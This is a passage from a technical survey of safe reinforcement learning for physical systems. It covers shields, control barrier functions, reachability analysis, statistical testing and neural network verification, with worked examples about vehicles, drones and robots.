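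Like a chance constraint, the comparison treats all episodes over the limit the same, however high their cost. If the reference is stricter than any policy can achieve in the environment, the difference never disappears and training may remain in recovery mode. The method can also miss rare accidents because it depends on which episodes the agent happens to run. An accident that occurs once in 1,000 episodes is absent from 97% of batches of 30.

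## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs

A policy can meet its cost limit on average and still propose a disastrous action in a state that training rarely covered. An action filter tests each proposed action against a model of the environment just before the agent takes it, and replaces any action that fails. The policy can be any neural network, because the test's only inputs are the proposed action and the current state.

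*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that tests actions, a fallback policy, and a rule for intervening. The monitor has to check more than the next state. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 50 km/h has not crashed, but no action can prevent the crash. The filter therefore needs a set of safe states that the fallback policy can keep the system in forever. If the agent starts in this set and the filter passes only actions that keep it there, a safe action is always available at the next step. An exploring agent builds up such a set from measurements, whereas a filter's designer usually computes it from a model beforehand.

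### Building a shield

A shield is a filter that designers build with formal methods. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designers start with a formal safety rule, such as "the car never reaches the wall", and an abstract model of the environment. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, which for a delivery drone includes the temperature and the destination. To get an absolute guarantee, designers treat every uncertain event as the move of an opponent who wants the agent to fail.

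Suppose a car drives along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it lowers its speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and then moves that many cells. The computation works backwards from the crash:

1. It marks every state in which the car has reached the wall.
2. It marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state. At distance 2 and speed 3, even braking moves the car 2 cells, into the wall.
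3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no new states. At distance 3 and speed 3, braking takes the car to distance 1 and speed 2, from where it can no longer stop in time. The other actions hit the wall at once.
4. In each unmarked state, it permits only the actions that are certain to lead to another unmarked state.

At distance 4 and speed 3, the car can still stop, but only if it brakes immediately, so the shield allows only braking. At distance 5 and speed 2, the car may brake or keep its speed but may not accelerate. If the car's starting state is marked, no shield can guarantee that the car follows the rule, and the designer has to relax it.

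The computing time is proportional to the size of the model, and current methods can handle billions of states. But each added feature multiplies the number of states, so realistic models can still be too large.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and then overrule it. Overruling is easier to add to an existing learning algorithm, but the algorithm can then credit a reward to the wrong action. If the car chooses to accelerate and the shield makes it brake, the algorithm should credit the resulting reward to braking.

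In one simulation, a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone tried to hit it. The shielded agent never broke the safety rule during training. It also learned the task much faster than an unshielded agent, because the shield already handled the hardest part, avoiding the other drone.

### Permitting a small risk

A shield can be useless if it is designed for the worst outcome of every uncertainty. If the car's brakes might fail at any step, the worst case is that they fail at every step. Any movement towards the wall is then unsafe, so the shield keeps the car parked.

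A probabilistic shield uses the probability of each outcome instead. It permits action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\min_{\pi}\ \Pr\big(\text{unsafe state within } h \text{ steps}\mid s,a,\pi\big)\le\varepsilon ,$$

where π is the agent's behaviour after the action. The horizon $h$ has to be finite because even a very rare failure becomes almost certain over an unlimited run.

Suppose the brakes fail with probability 1% at each step, leaving the speed unchanged. At distance 4 and speed 3, the car must brake successfully three times in a row, so its risk of crashing is $1-0.99^3$, or about 3%. At distance 6 and the same speed, the risk is about 1%. If ε is 2%, the shield blocks an action that would bring the car to distance 4 at this speed but allows one that would bring it to distance 6.

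The risk of a whole run can exceed the threshold ε. Suppose ε is 10%, the horizon is four steps, and a risky manoeuvre causes a crash 8% of the time. The shield permits the manoeuvre at every step, because the agent could always behave safely afterwards. An agent that performs it four times has a 28% chance of crashing. A shield could track the risks already taken, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this is hard to compute and tends to be too cautious, since it counts risks that the agent has already survived.

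Tolerating some risk can still be worthwhile. In another drone simulation, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. With ε at zero, the agent took a long detour around a building. With ε at 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

### Control barrier functions

These shields work on a list of separate states, but a vehicle's position and speed vary continuously. A control barrier function $h(x)$ describes a continuous safe set with a single number, which is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. In its simplest form, the filter requires

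$$\dot h \ge -\alpha\,h ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and α is a positive constant. The system may approach the boundary quickly from far away, but the permitted speed of approach falls to zero at the boundary itself. Among all actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. With $h=d-1$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall in metres, and α = 0.5 per second, the filter limits the approach speed to $0.5\times(d-1)$ metres per second. At 5 metres the limit is 2 metres per second, so the filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 to 2. At 1.2 metres the limit is 0.1. The filter leaves motion parallel to the wall unchanged. Even if the vehicle always approaches at the limit, it never reaches the 1-metre boundary, because its distance from the boundary shrinks by 90% every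 4.6 seconds.

Now suppose that a side wind, which the model leaves out, pushes the vehicle towards the wall at 0.3 metres per second. At the 1-metre line, the filter permits no further approach, but the wind carries the vehicle across. The limit then becomes negative, which means that the vehicle must back away. It settles where its retreat exactly cancels the drift:

$$0.5\,(d-1)=-0.3,\qquad\text{so } d=0.4 \text{ metres}.$$

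Kolathaya and Ames (2018) prove a general version of this result in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. If a disturbance can lower $h$ at a rate of at most ι, the system stays within the larger set where $h\ge-\iota/\alpha$. Here ι/α is 0.3/0.5, so the vehicle can go up to 0.6 metres past the line.

The designer can fix this by adding a margin of 0.6 metres, so the filter enforces a distance of 1.6 metres. The vehicle then settles at 1 metre in the full wind, but stops at 1.6 metres when there is no wind. In a corridor 4 metres wide, a margin at both walls reduces the usable strip from 2 metres to 0.8. If the designer has underestimated the wind and the drift is really 0.5 metres per second, the vehicle settles at only 0.6 metres.

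Raising α to 2 would reduce the overshoot to 0.15 metres without a margin. But the vehicle could then approach at 8 metres per second from 5 metres away, and to stay within the limit it would have to brake at 16 metres per second squared, roughly twice what a car can do. A valid barrier function must respect such physical limits. Wang and colleagues note that there are systematic ways to construct barrier functions for some kinds of system, but no universal formula.

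A small disturbance can also cause a large overshoot. Kolathaya and Ames describe a system whose state must stay at or below 2, and does so without a controller when undisturbed. A constant disturbance of 1 sends the state from 2 towards infinity, because the disturbance's effect grows with the square of the state. A controller designed to account for this disturbance keeps the state below 2.25.

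A barrier filter can also stop the agent from finishing its task. If a vehicle's destination lies directly behind a pillar, all of its velocity points at the pillar. The filter removes that velocity, so the vehicle slows to a stop in front of the pillar and stays there. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists such deadlocks as an open problem, along with states in which no available action satisfies the filter's condition.

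### Reachability analysis

Many different barrier functions can be valid for the same system, and most of them exclude some states that are in fact safe. Reachability analysis computes the largest possible safe set. For each state $x$, it finds how far from failure the system can stay under the best possible control:

$$V(x)=\max_{\text{control}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(x_t).$$

Here $\ell(x_t)$ is the distance to the nearest failure at time $t$, and is negative after a failure. A state is safe if $V(x)$ is at least zero. When there are disturbances, the calculation assumes the worst one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The calculation treats one aircraft as an opponent and finds every position from which it could get within five miles of the other, whatever the other's pilot does.

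A vehicle that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop from speed $v$, so its largest safe set contains every state where $d-1\ge v^2/8$. At 8 metres per second, it can wait until it is 9 metres from the wall and then brake as hard as possible. The barrier filter with α = 0.5 would have slowed it to 4 metres per second by that point. Reachability therefore allows more freedom, but Wang and colleagues warn that switching abruptly to the fallback policy can make the motion jerky if the learned policy keeps pushing towards the boundary.

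Few systems have such a formula, so the standard method calculates $V$ at every point of a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional grid has 10,000 points and a six-dimensional grid has $10^{12}$. At 4 bytes per point, storing the six-dimensional values alone takes 4 terabytes. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables.

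Faster hardware helps only within that limit. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-dimensional grid of about 920,000 cells in 16 milliseconds, fast enough to repeat while a robot is moving. A grid of 6.8 million cells takes 0.22 seconds. At that rate, $10^{12}$ cells would take about nine hours, and a finer grid also needs more time steps.

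The speed matters because a safe set computed in advance becomes wrong when conditions change. Suppose rain halves the vehicle's braking power. It now needs 16 metres to stop from 8 metres per second, but the old filter doesn't brake until the wall is 9 metres away. The vehicle hits the wall at about 5 metres per second, even though the filter worked as designed.

For larger systems, designers can train a neural network to approximate $V$, but the approximation has errors. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) tested two filters on two tasks with a simulated car that had more than 40 observed variables. One filter used a learned approximation of $V$ directly. It allowed some violations during training, though fewer than either comparison method without a filter. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by a learned fallback policy, and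 allowed the action only if the car then came safely to a stop. It had no violations in either task over five repetitions. Its guarantee depends on the simulation matching what the car will really do, but not on the network's accuracy, because the filter rejects the action if a poor fallback policy fails the simulated test.

### Learning the model while the filter runs

If the dynamics are unknown, the agent can learn a model of them and account for the model's uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and a small set of states that this controller is known to keep the system inside. The agent may leave the set as long as the backup controller could bring it back.

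Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and then followed the backup controller for up to $N$ steps. Gaussian processes fitted to the agent's own experience give an average prediction and an uncertainty for each step, which define an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield permits the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the known set. Otherwise the backup controller acts. This resembles SOOPER's rule for switching to a known safe policy, but it checks the predicted states instead of an expected total cost.

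Each step has a tolerated probability of failure, and these probabilities add up over the run. With a tolerance of 0.01% per step, the theorem guarantees a safe run of 1,000 steps with at least 90% probability if the model is well calibrated. The proof also assumes that the dynamics are smooth, the prediction errors are close to normally distributed, and the backup controller and its set are valid. To provide such a set, someone must already know how the system behaves near its resting point, so the dynamics can't be completely unknown.

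The table compares the shield with CPO and with a multiplier method on four of Goodall and Belardinelli's ten simulated tasks. Each entry gives the average reward and, in brackets, the measured probability of safety at the end of training.

| Task | Recovery-based shield | CPO | Multiplier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving up a mountain without hitting a wall | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
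| Balancing a pole at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152 (98.0%) | 171 (81.1%) |
| Steering around a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield reached a measured safety of 100% in all ten tasks, but only after the model became accurate. Early in training, when an agent in an unfamiliar environment most needs protection, poor calibration led to violations. The comparison also favours the shield, since CPO and the multiplier method had no backup controller.

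For the hopping robot, the known set was too small. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed safe and earned a reward of 1,000 for staying upright for 1,000 steps, but it did not learn to hop.

### Removing the filter after training

A filter that runs on a real robot needs accurate measurements and computing time at every step. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore use a barrier filter only during training in simulation, and aim for a policy that remains safe without it.

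Because the filter has only one linear condition, a short formula gives its answer. If $v$ is the proposed velocity and $\nabla h$ is the direction in which $h$ increases fastest, the filter leaves $v$ alone when $\nabla h\cdot v\ge-\alpha h$ and otherwise changes it to

$$v_{\text{safe}}=v+\frac{-\alpha h-\nabla h\cdot v}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^2}\,\nabla h .$$

The agent also loses reward when its proposal breaks the condition, and loses more the further the proposal is from the filtered action. Without this penalty, an agent has no reason to propose safe actions. Whether it proposes to approach the wall at 3 metres per second or at 10, the filter lowers the speed to 2, and the agent receives the same reward.

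Yang and colleagues tested each part's contribution in a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal.

| Training | Filter kept at run time | No filter at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

An agent trained with only the filter did worse after the filter was removed than an agent that had never had one. Most of the success without a filter seems to come from the penalty, since the difference between 92.7% with both parts and 91.9% with the penalty alone could easily be chance in 1,000 trials. The filter's contribution is clearer when random disturbances affect the motion, with 91.7% success for both parts and 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which the penalty could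 not do.

Yang and colleagues then trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran it on the real machine without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands would have led it into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, while a policy trained without the filter and penalty stumbled on them. Yang and colleagues report no failure rate for the real robot.

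Their theorem does not cover these runs. It concerns a filtered agent that sets its own velocity directly, and it proves that

$$h_k\ \ge\ (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)^k\,h_0-\frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t},$$

where $h_k$ is the barrier value after $k$ steps of length $\Delta t$, and $\mu(\Delta t)$ bounds the error from holding each command for a whole step. For the wall example, μ is zero and the steps may last at most 2 seconds. If the vehicle held its permitted speed of 2 metres per second for 3 seconds from a distance of 5 metres, it would hit the wall. The humanoid's simulation used steps of 5 milliseconds, so this error was tiny. But once the filter is gone, nothing enforces the inequality, and the evidence for safety consists only of the trials that went well.

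Oh and colleagues' main theorem also requires the filter to stay in place. The theorem is about a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest safe set. They prove that if an agent learns a nearly optimal policy with such a filter in place, the policy and filter together perform nearly as well as the best policy that never fails. The policy may continue to propose unsafe actions, so the theorem doesn't show that the policy is safe without the filter.

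### What the model has to get right

Keeping the filter also lets designers retrain or replace the policy without repeating the safety analysis, because the guarantee depends on the model, the fallback and the measurements, and holds whatever actions the policy proposes. Proving properties of the network itself is usually much harder than measuring a vehicle's braking distance.

The filter's model, however, has to be right wherever the filter relies on it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield gives no protection against a state that its model wrongly treats as harmless, and that it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. Engineers therefore have to verify the model instead of the policy. This works well for a familiar machine in a controlled setting, where they can test the model directly. In an unknown environment, the missing facts are often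 the ones the filter needs, such as wind strength or road grip. The designer can assume wide limits for these values, which rules out some safe states, or let the agent learn them and accept a weaker guarantee until it has.

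## Checking a trained policy before it is used

A policy that runs without an action filter, as the humanoid robot's does, needs direct evidence that it is safe. Its designer can run it many times and count the failures, or try to prove that it cannot fail under stated conditions.

### How many trials without a failure are enough

Suppose the policy fails in each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. The derivation in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) starts from the probability of $n$ trials without a failure, which is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, a policy with a failure rate of $p$ or more must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

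$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. It takes 299 trials to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. At ten minutes per trial, three million trials would take one machine 57 years, or 100 machines about seven months.

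In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 3%. The rule works for more than about 30 trials, and smaller numbers need the exact formula. Many of the experiments described so far used five training runs. Even if none of the five had a violation, the true rate could be as high as 45% of runs.

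A policy can also fail the test even if it is safe enough. If its true failure rate is one in two million, half the permitted rate, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. After one failure, the designer needs about 4.7 million trials in total to reach the same conclusion. Retraining the policy to remove the fault resets the count to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different policy. Testing many candidates and keeping one that passes is also misleading. If 20 policies all have failure rates exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

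### When conditions change after testing

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the policy will be used. Repeating a simulation does not always add independent trials. If a simulator has 1,000 road layouts and nothing else varies, three million runs give no more information than one run on each layout. Even if those layouts are a random sample of real roads, completing all 1,000 without a failure rules out only failure rates above 0.3%.

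A change of conditions can make a correct test result irrelevant. Suppose a driving policy fails once in ten million trips on dry roads and once in 100 trips on ice. It will probably complete three million dry trials without failing, which seems to rule out a failure rate above about one in a million. If 1% of its real trips are icy, it fails about once in 10,000 trips, or 100 times that rate.

More generally, if a share $q$ of real use falls outside the tested conditions and the failure rate inside them is at most $p$, the overall rate can be as high as

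$$(1-q)\,p+q .$$

A designer who wants to guarantee a failure rate of one in a million from tests alone must know that untested conditions make up less than one use in a million. A known change in how often a tested condition occurs is easier to handle. If icy trips make up 0.1% of the tests but 1% of real use, and the ice is similar in both, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests. Running ten times as many trials then restores the original bound.

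### Proving a property of the network

Random trials can miss a narrow range of inputs on which the network behaves badly. Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs at once. A program called a verifier calculates a set that contains every output the network could produce from those inputs, then checks that this set lies within the permitted limits.

Most of these networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network that adds $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, for inputs between −1 and 1. The sum never exceeds 1, because the two units are never active together. But a simple verifier bounds each unit on its own, between 0 and 1, so it can only bound the sum between 0 and 2. If the safe limit for the sum is 1.5, the network is safe but the verifier cannot prove it. Checking negative and positive inputs separately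 solves this, because only one unit is active in each case.

A larger network may need a split for every unit that could be either active or inactive. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, the number of cases can therefore grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The reason is that a network can encode the 3-SAT puzzles used in the planning proofs. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" becomes

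$$1-\text{ReLU}\big(1-x-(1-y)-z\big),$$

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. Proving that the sum over all clauses never reaches the number of clauses means proving that the puzzle has no solution. (Further units exclude inputs between 0 and 1.) The *Reluplex* method postpones the splits for as long as possible. It could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, including a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks had 300 units each.

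Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the same as in the previous year's competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

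Network size is a poor guide to how much a proof covers. Verifiers can handle large networks if the inputs barely vary, because a small set of inputs leaves few units undecided. One group of problems in the 2026 competition concerns indoor robots whose cameras move by around a hundredth of a millimetre. But even small sets can be difficult to verify. For one image classifier trained specifically to allow proofs, α,β-CROWN reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds on 14% of the test images, even though each pixel could change by only 2 brightness levels out of 255.

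Verifiers are software too, and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong verdict or left out a required counterexample. The winner made one such error, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI tool Claude Code, came second and made none. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof with every positive verdict, so that a separate program can check the verdict.

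### Following the policy over many steps

Proving that a whole run is safe requires more than a proof about one decision. At every step, the verifier has to compute which actions the policy could take from the set of possible states, then use a model of the environment to compute which states could follow. This is the reachability analysis used for filters, but with the trained policy choosing the actions.

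The calculated set can grow even when the real one shrinks. Suppose a vehicle is up to 1 metre off its path, and its policy corrects half of the error at each step. After one step, the true error is at most 0.5 metres. A verifier that treats the error and the correction as unrelated subtracts a number between −0.5 and 0.5 from one between −1 and 1, so it calculates a maximum error of 1.5 metres. After ten steps, the true error is at most a millimetre, but the calculated maximum is 58 metres.

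Better verifiers keep track of how the quantities depend on each other. Many use zonotopes, which are sets of the form

$$\{\,c+G\beta:\ \beta\in[-1,1]^q\,\},$$

where $c$ is the centre, each component of β is a separate source of uncertainty, and $G$ records how it affects each variable. In the example, the error is β and the correction is 0.5β, so the difference is exactly 0.5β. ReLUs and curved motion do not fit this form exactly, however. The verifier has to enlarge the set to cover the mismatch, and these additions accumulate over the run.

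*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 such problems. No policy had more than about 1,000 units or five hidden layers. The table shows three of the harder problems.

| Task | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches and holds a height | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting region 100 times narrower |
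| Spacecraft, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, keeps to a speed limit while docking | 40 | No tool proved it for all the starting states |
| Cart balances a pole | 500 | CORA proved it after reducing each starting range to 40% |

In the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but the set of states CORA calculated grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach found a proof only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. On all 12 problems, the tools could prove essentially the same things as in 2025, although some tools had become faster. Proofs over whole runs therefore remain limited mostly to tens of steps, and to small policies, far smaller than the networks that verifiers can handle for a single decision.

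### Training a policy to be easier to verify

If a policy reacts strongly to small changes in its observations, the calculated sets grow quickly. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train the policy to react less strongly. At each training step, their method takes all observations within a distance ε of the current state $s$ and passes this set through the policy network. The result is a set of actions with centre $c$ and, for a single control, width $w$. In its simpler version, the method adjusts the policy to increase

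$$Q(s,c)-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\ln w ,$$

where $Q$ is a critic's estimate of future reward and η sets the importance of robustness. If two policies earn the same reward but one reacts ten times as strongly to measurement errors, its penalty is larger by $2.3\,\eta/\varepsilon$. A second version also passes the set of actions through the critic and penalises the spread of the estimated rewards.

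Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and two quadrotor tasks, using policies with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. For each policy, they calculated a lower limit on the total reward that holds for every permitted observation error. They could verify the set-based policies for errors up to nine times as large as they could for policies from standard training. Policies trained against particular attacks resisted those attacks, but their proven worst case was no better than that of policies from standard training.

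The gain was not limited to the tool that Wendl and colleagues develop themselves, CORA, as the verification times for the navigation task show.

| Verifier | Standard policy | Set-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 seconds | 2 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 seconds | 21 seconds |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 4 seconds |
| NNV | No proof | 1,903 seconds |

Sasaki and colleagues found a similar difference in 2026. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 640 parts for a standard policy but only 25 for a set-based one.

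The simpler version took up to about twice as long to train as the standard method, and the other version took about four to five times as long. The simpler version made one quadrotor reach its goal more slowly, and it can earn less reward than standard training when observation errors are small. Training this way does not provide any guarantee by itself, so the designer still has to verify each policy. Wendl and colleagues could not calculate a proven lower limit for complex simulated robots, so they had to rely on attacks.

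### Robustness without a proof

Regularisation is a common way to make policies for such robots more robust. It adds a penalty to the training objective for reacting badly to small changes in the observations. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) analyses three such methods. SA-Reg penalises changes in the action probabilities, Radial trains on the worst action probabilities that a changed observation could cause, and WocaR-RL favours actions that remain good under attack.

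Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected discounted reward and $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ its reward under the worst permitted changes. For SA-Reg, Andam and colleagues correct an error in the original bound and obtain

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{TV}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference that the changes can make to the probability of any set of actions. They prove similar bounds for Radial and WocaR-RL, each of which contains the SA-Reg penalty as an extra term. This explains why adding SA-Reg to either method had improved robustness in earlier work. As a guarantee, the bound is very loose. With $R_{\max}=1$ and γ = 0.99, the factor is 20,000, while no two policies can differ by more than 200 in total reward. The bound therefore says nothing unless the action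 probabilities change by less than 1 percentage point on average.

Designers usually choose a fixed weight for the penalty by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on the loss under attack, such as 20% of the current reward, and adjust the weight as they would adjust the multiplier for a cost limit. Their practical version leaves out some terms of the bound and estimates others from sampled runs, so the policy's loss can exceed the limit.

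Each method was tested on three simulated robots, against 2,328 attackers per robot. Most of the attackers were neural networks trained to choose the most damaging changes. The table gives some of the average rewards.

| Robot and method | No attack | Worst of three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 |
| Walker, WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,800 | 4,444 |
| Walker, Radial with adjusted weight | 5,585 | 4,644 |
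| Cheetah, SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| Cheetah, SA-Reg with adjusted weight | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper, SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Hopper, Radial with adjusted weight | 2,617 | 1,487 |

In the first row, the policy with the highest normal reward on the walker lost 97% of that reward under attack, so ordinary trials can reveal very little about how a policy will perform under attack. Adjusting the weight gave the best worst-case result on all three robots, but the hopper still lost 43% of its reward. The figures are somewhat favourable to every method, because Andam and colleagues report the policy that did best under attack out of several candidates.

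Testing a policy against many attackers does not support a calculation like the one for random trials, because the attackers are not a random sample of possible changes and a stronger one may exist. An attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the result it produced, while a proof puts a limit on how bad the worst case can be.

### Hazards missing from both tests and model

A proof covers every state and disturbance within its stated limits, however rare, but only for the model that the verifier used. Small differences in the model can reverse the result. In the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, three tools proved that a pendulum policy meets its requirement if it updates its control 20 times a second. A fourth tool, immrax, modelled the control as updating continuously, and the same policy failed under that model.

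Trials on the real machine do not need a model, so they can reveal hazards that nobody thought of, but only those that occur during the trials. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery drone stays clear of buildings in winds of up to 10 metres per second, and then complete 3,000 summer flights without a failure. The proof covers rare gusts that never occurred in those flights, while the flights could have exposed a loose sensor that the proof's model leaves out. Neither covers ice on the propellers, which changes how the drone responds to its controls and never forms in summer, so more summer flights or a faster verifier would not help.

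Engineers can use recorded flights to check whether the real drone stays within the sets the model predicts, and widen the model's limits if it does not. Wendl and colleagues point to methods of this kind. The recordings cover only the conditions in which someone flew the drone. The operator can also ground the drone below freezing, which keeps it within the tested conditions, but someone must first recognise that temperature matters.

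## How much task performance safety costs

Grounding a drone in freezing weather makes it safer, but the drone delivers nothing until the weather warms up. Cost limits, action filters and safety margins can similarly reduce reward. Part of this loss is unavoidable because safety and the task conflict, and the rest comes from how the agent learns.

### The reward–cost frontier

A cost limit can only take policies away from the agent. Let $V^*(b)$ be the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most $b$, and let $V^*(\infty)$ be the highest without a limit. Then

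$$V^*(b)\le V^*(\infty).$$

The highest expected reward within the cost limit $b$, written $V^*(b)$, equals the highest expected reward without a limit if at least one of the best unconstrained policies already stays within $b$. The curve of $V^*(b)$ for all values of $b$ is the reward–cost frontier. No policy lies above it, and for any policy below it, another policy achieves more reward within the same limit.

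Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The slow one has a reward of 40 and a cost of 5, the medium one a reward of 70 and a cost of 15, and the fast one a reward of 80 and a cost of 35. The robot can also choose between two routes at random, which gives an average reward and cost on the straight line between them. When the limit on cost is between 5 and 15, tightening it by one unit lowers the best possible average reward by 3. Between 15 and 35, the reward falls by only 0.5 per unit, and above 35 the limit makes no difference. These slopes are the ideal values of the multiplier λ, as in the earlier example with two policies.

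The multiplier can badly underestimate how much reward is lost when the limit is lowered by a large amount. Because policies can be mixed at random, the frontier never gets flatter as the limit falls. Lowering the limit by Δ therefore loses at least λΔ in reward, while raising it by Δ gains at most λΔ. In the example, lowering the limit from 25 to 5 loses 35 in reward, whereas λ = 0.5 predicts a loss of 10.

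Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents on *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, under safety limits of 15, 25 and 35. They used PPOLag, which combines the multiplier method with the learning algorithm PPO. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

### Where the lost reward goes

A speed limit conflicts with the goal of a robot that earns reward by running, and no algorithm can recover the reward lost to it. The other losses depend on the learner. An uncertain agent is conservative and rejects some policies that are within the limit. Imperfect optimisation may leave it with a poor policy when a better one was available. Safety requirements can also reduce exploration, so the agent never visits places where it would have found more reward.

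Let $V^*_{\text{cert}}(b)$ be the best reward among the policies that the agent can show to be within the limit, and $V^{\pi}$ the reward of the policy it learns. The total loss is then

$$V^*(\infty)-V^{\pi}=\underbrace{V^*(\infty)-V^*(b)}_{\text{conflict}}+\underbrace{V^*(b)-V^*_{\text{cert}}(b)}_{\text{conservatism}}+\underbrace{V^*_{\text{cert}}(b)-V^{\pi}}_{\text{optimisation, exploration}} .$$

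Reduced exploration can also increase the conservatism term, since an agent with less data can certify fewer policies.

Suppose the four values are 100, 90, 75 and 60. The agent earns 40 less than the best unconstrained policy, but only 10 of that loss comes from the conflict between goals. Researchers can rarely measure the first three values, so they compare the safe agent with an unconstrained agent that they have also trained imperfectly. If that agent earns 80, they measure a loss of 20, although the total loss is 40 and the unavoidable part is 10.

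In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) give an example in which the safety method CPO prevents useful exploration. It works like a room that the agent must enter to earn any reward, where one action is harmful and the other is safe. An untrained agent sometimes picks the harmful one, so entering is risky at first. When the limit on harm is zero, CPO takes the steps that reduce harm fastest, and those steps never make the agent enter more often. If the agent initially enters half the time, it can never earn more than half of what a completely safe policy could.

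SB-TRPO, their own method, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. They set this share at 75%, so updates can also improve the reward and, in the example, the agent can learn how to behave inside the room.

### What the standard benchmarks measure

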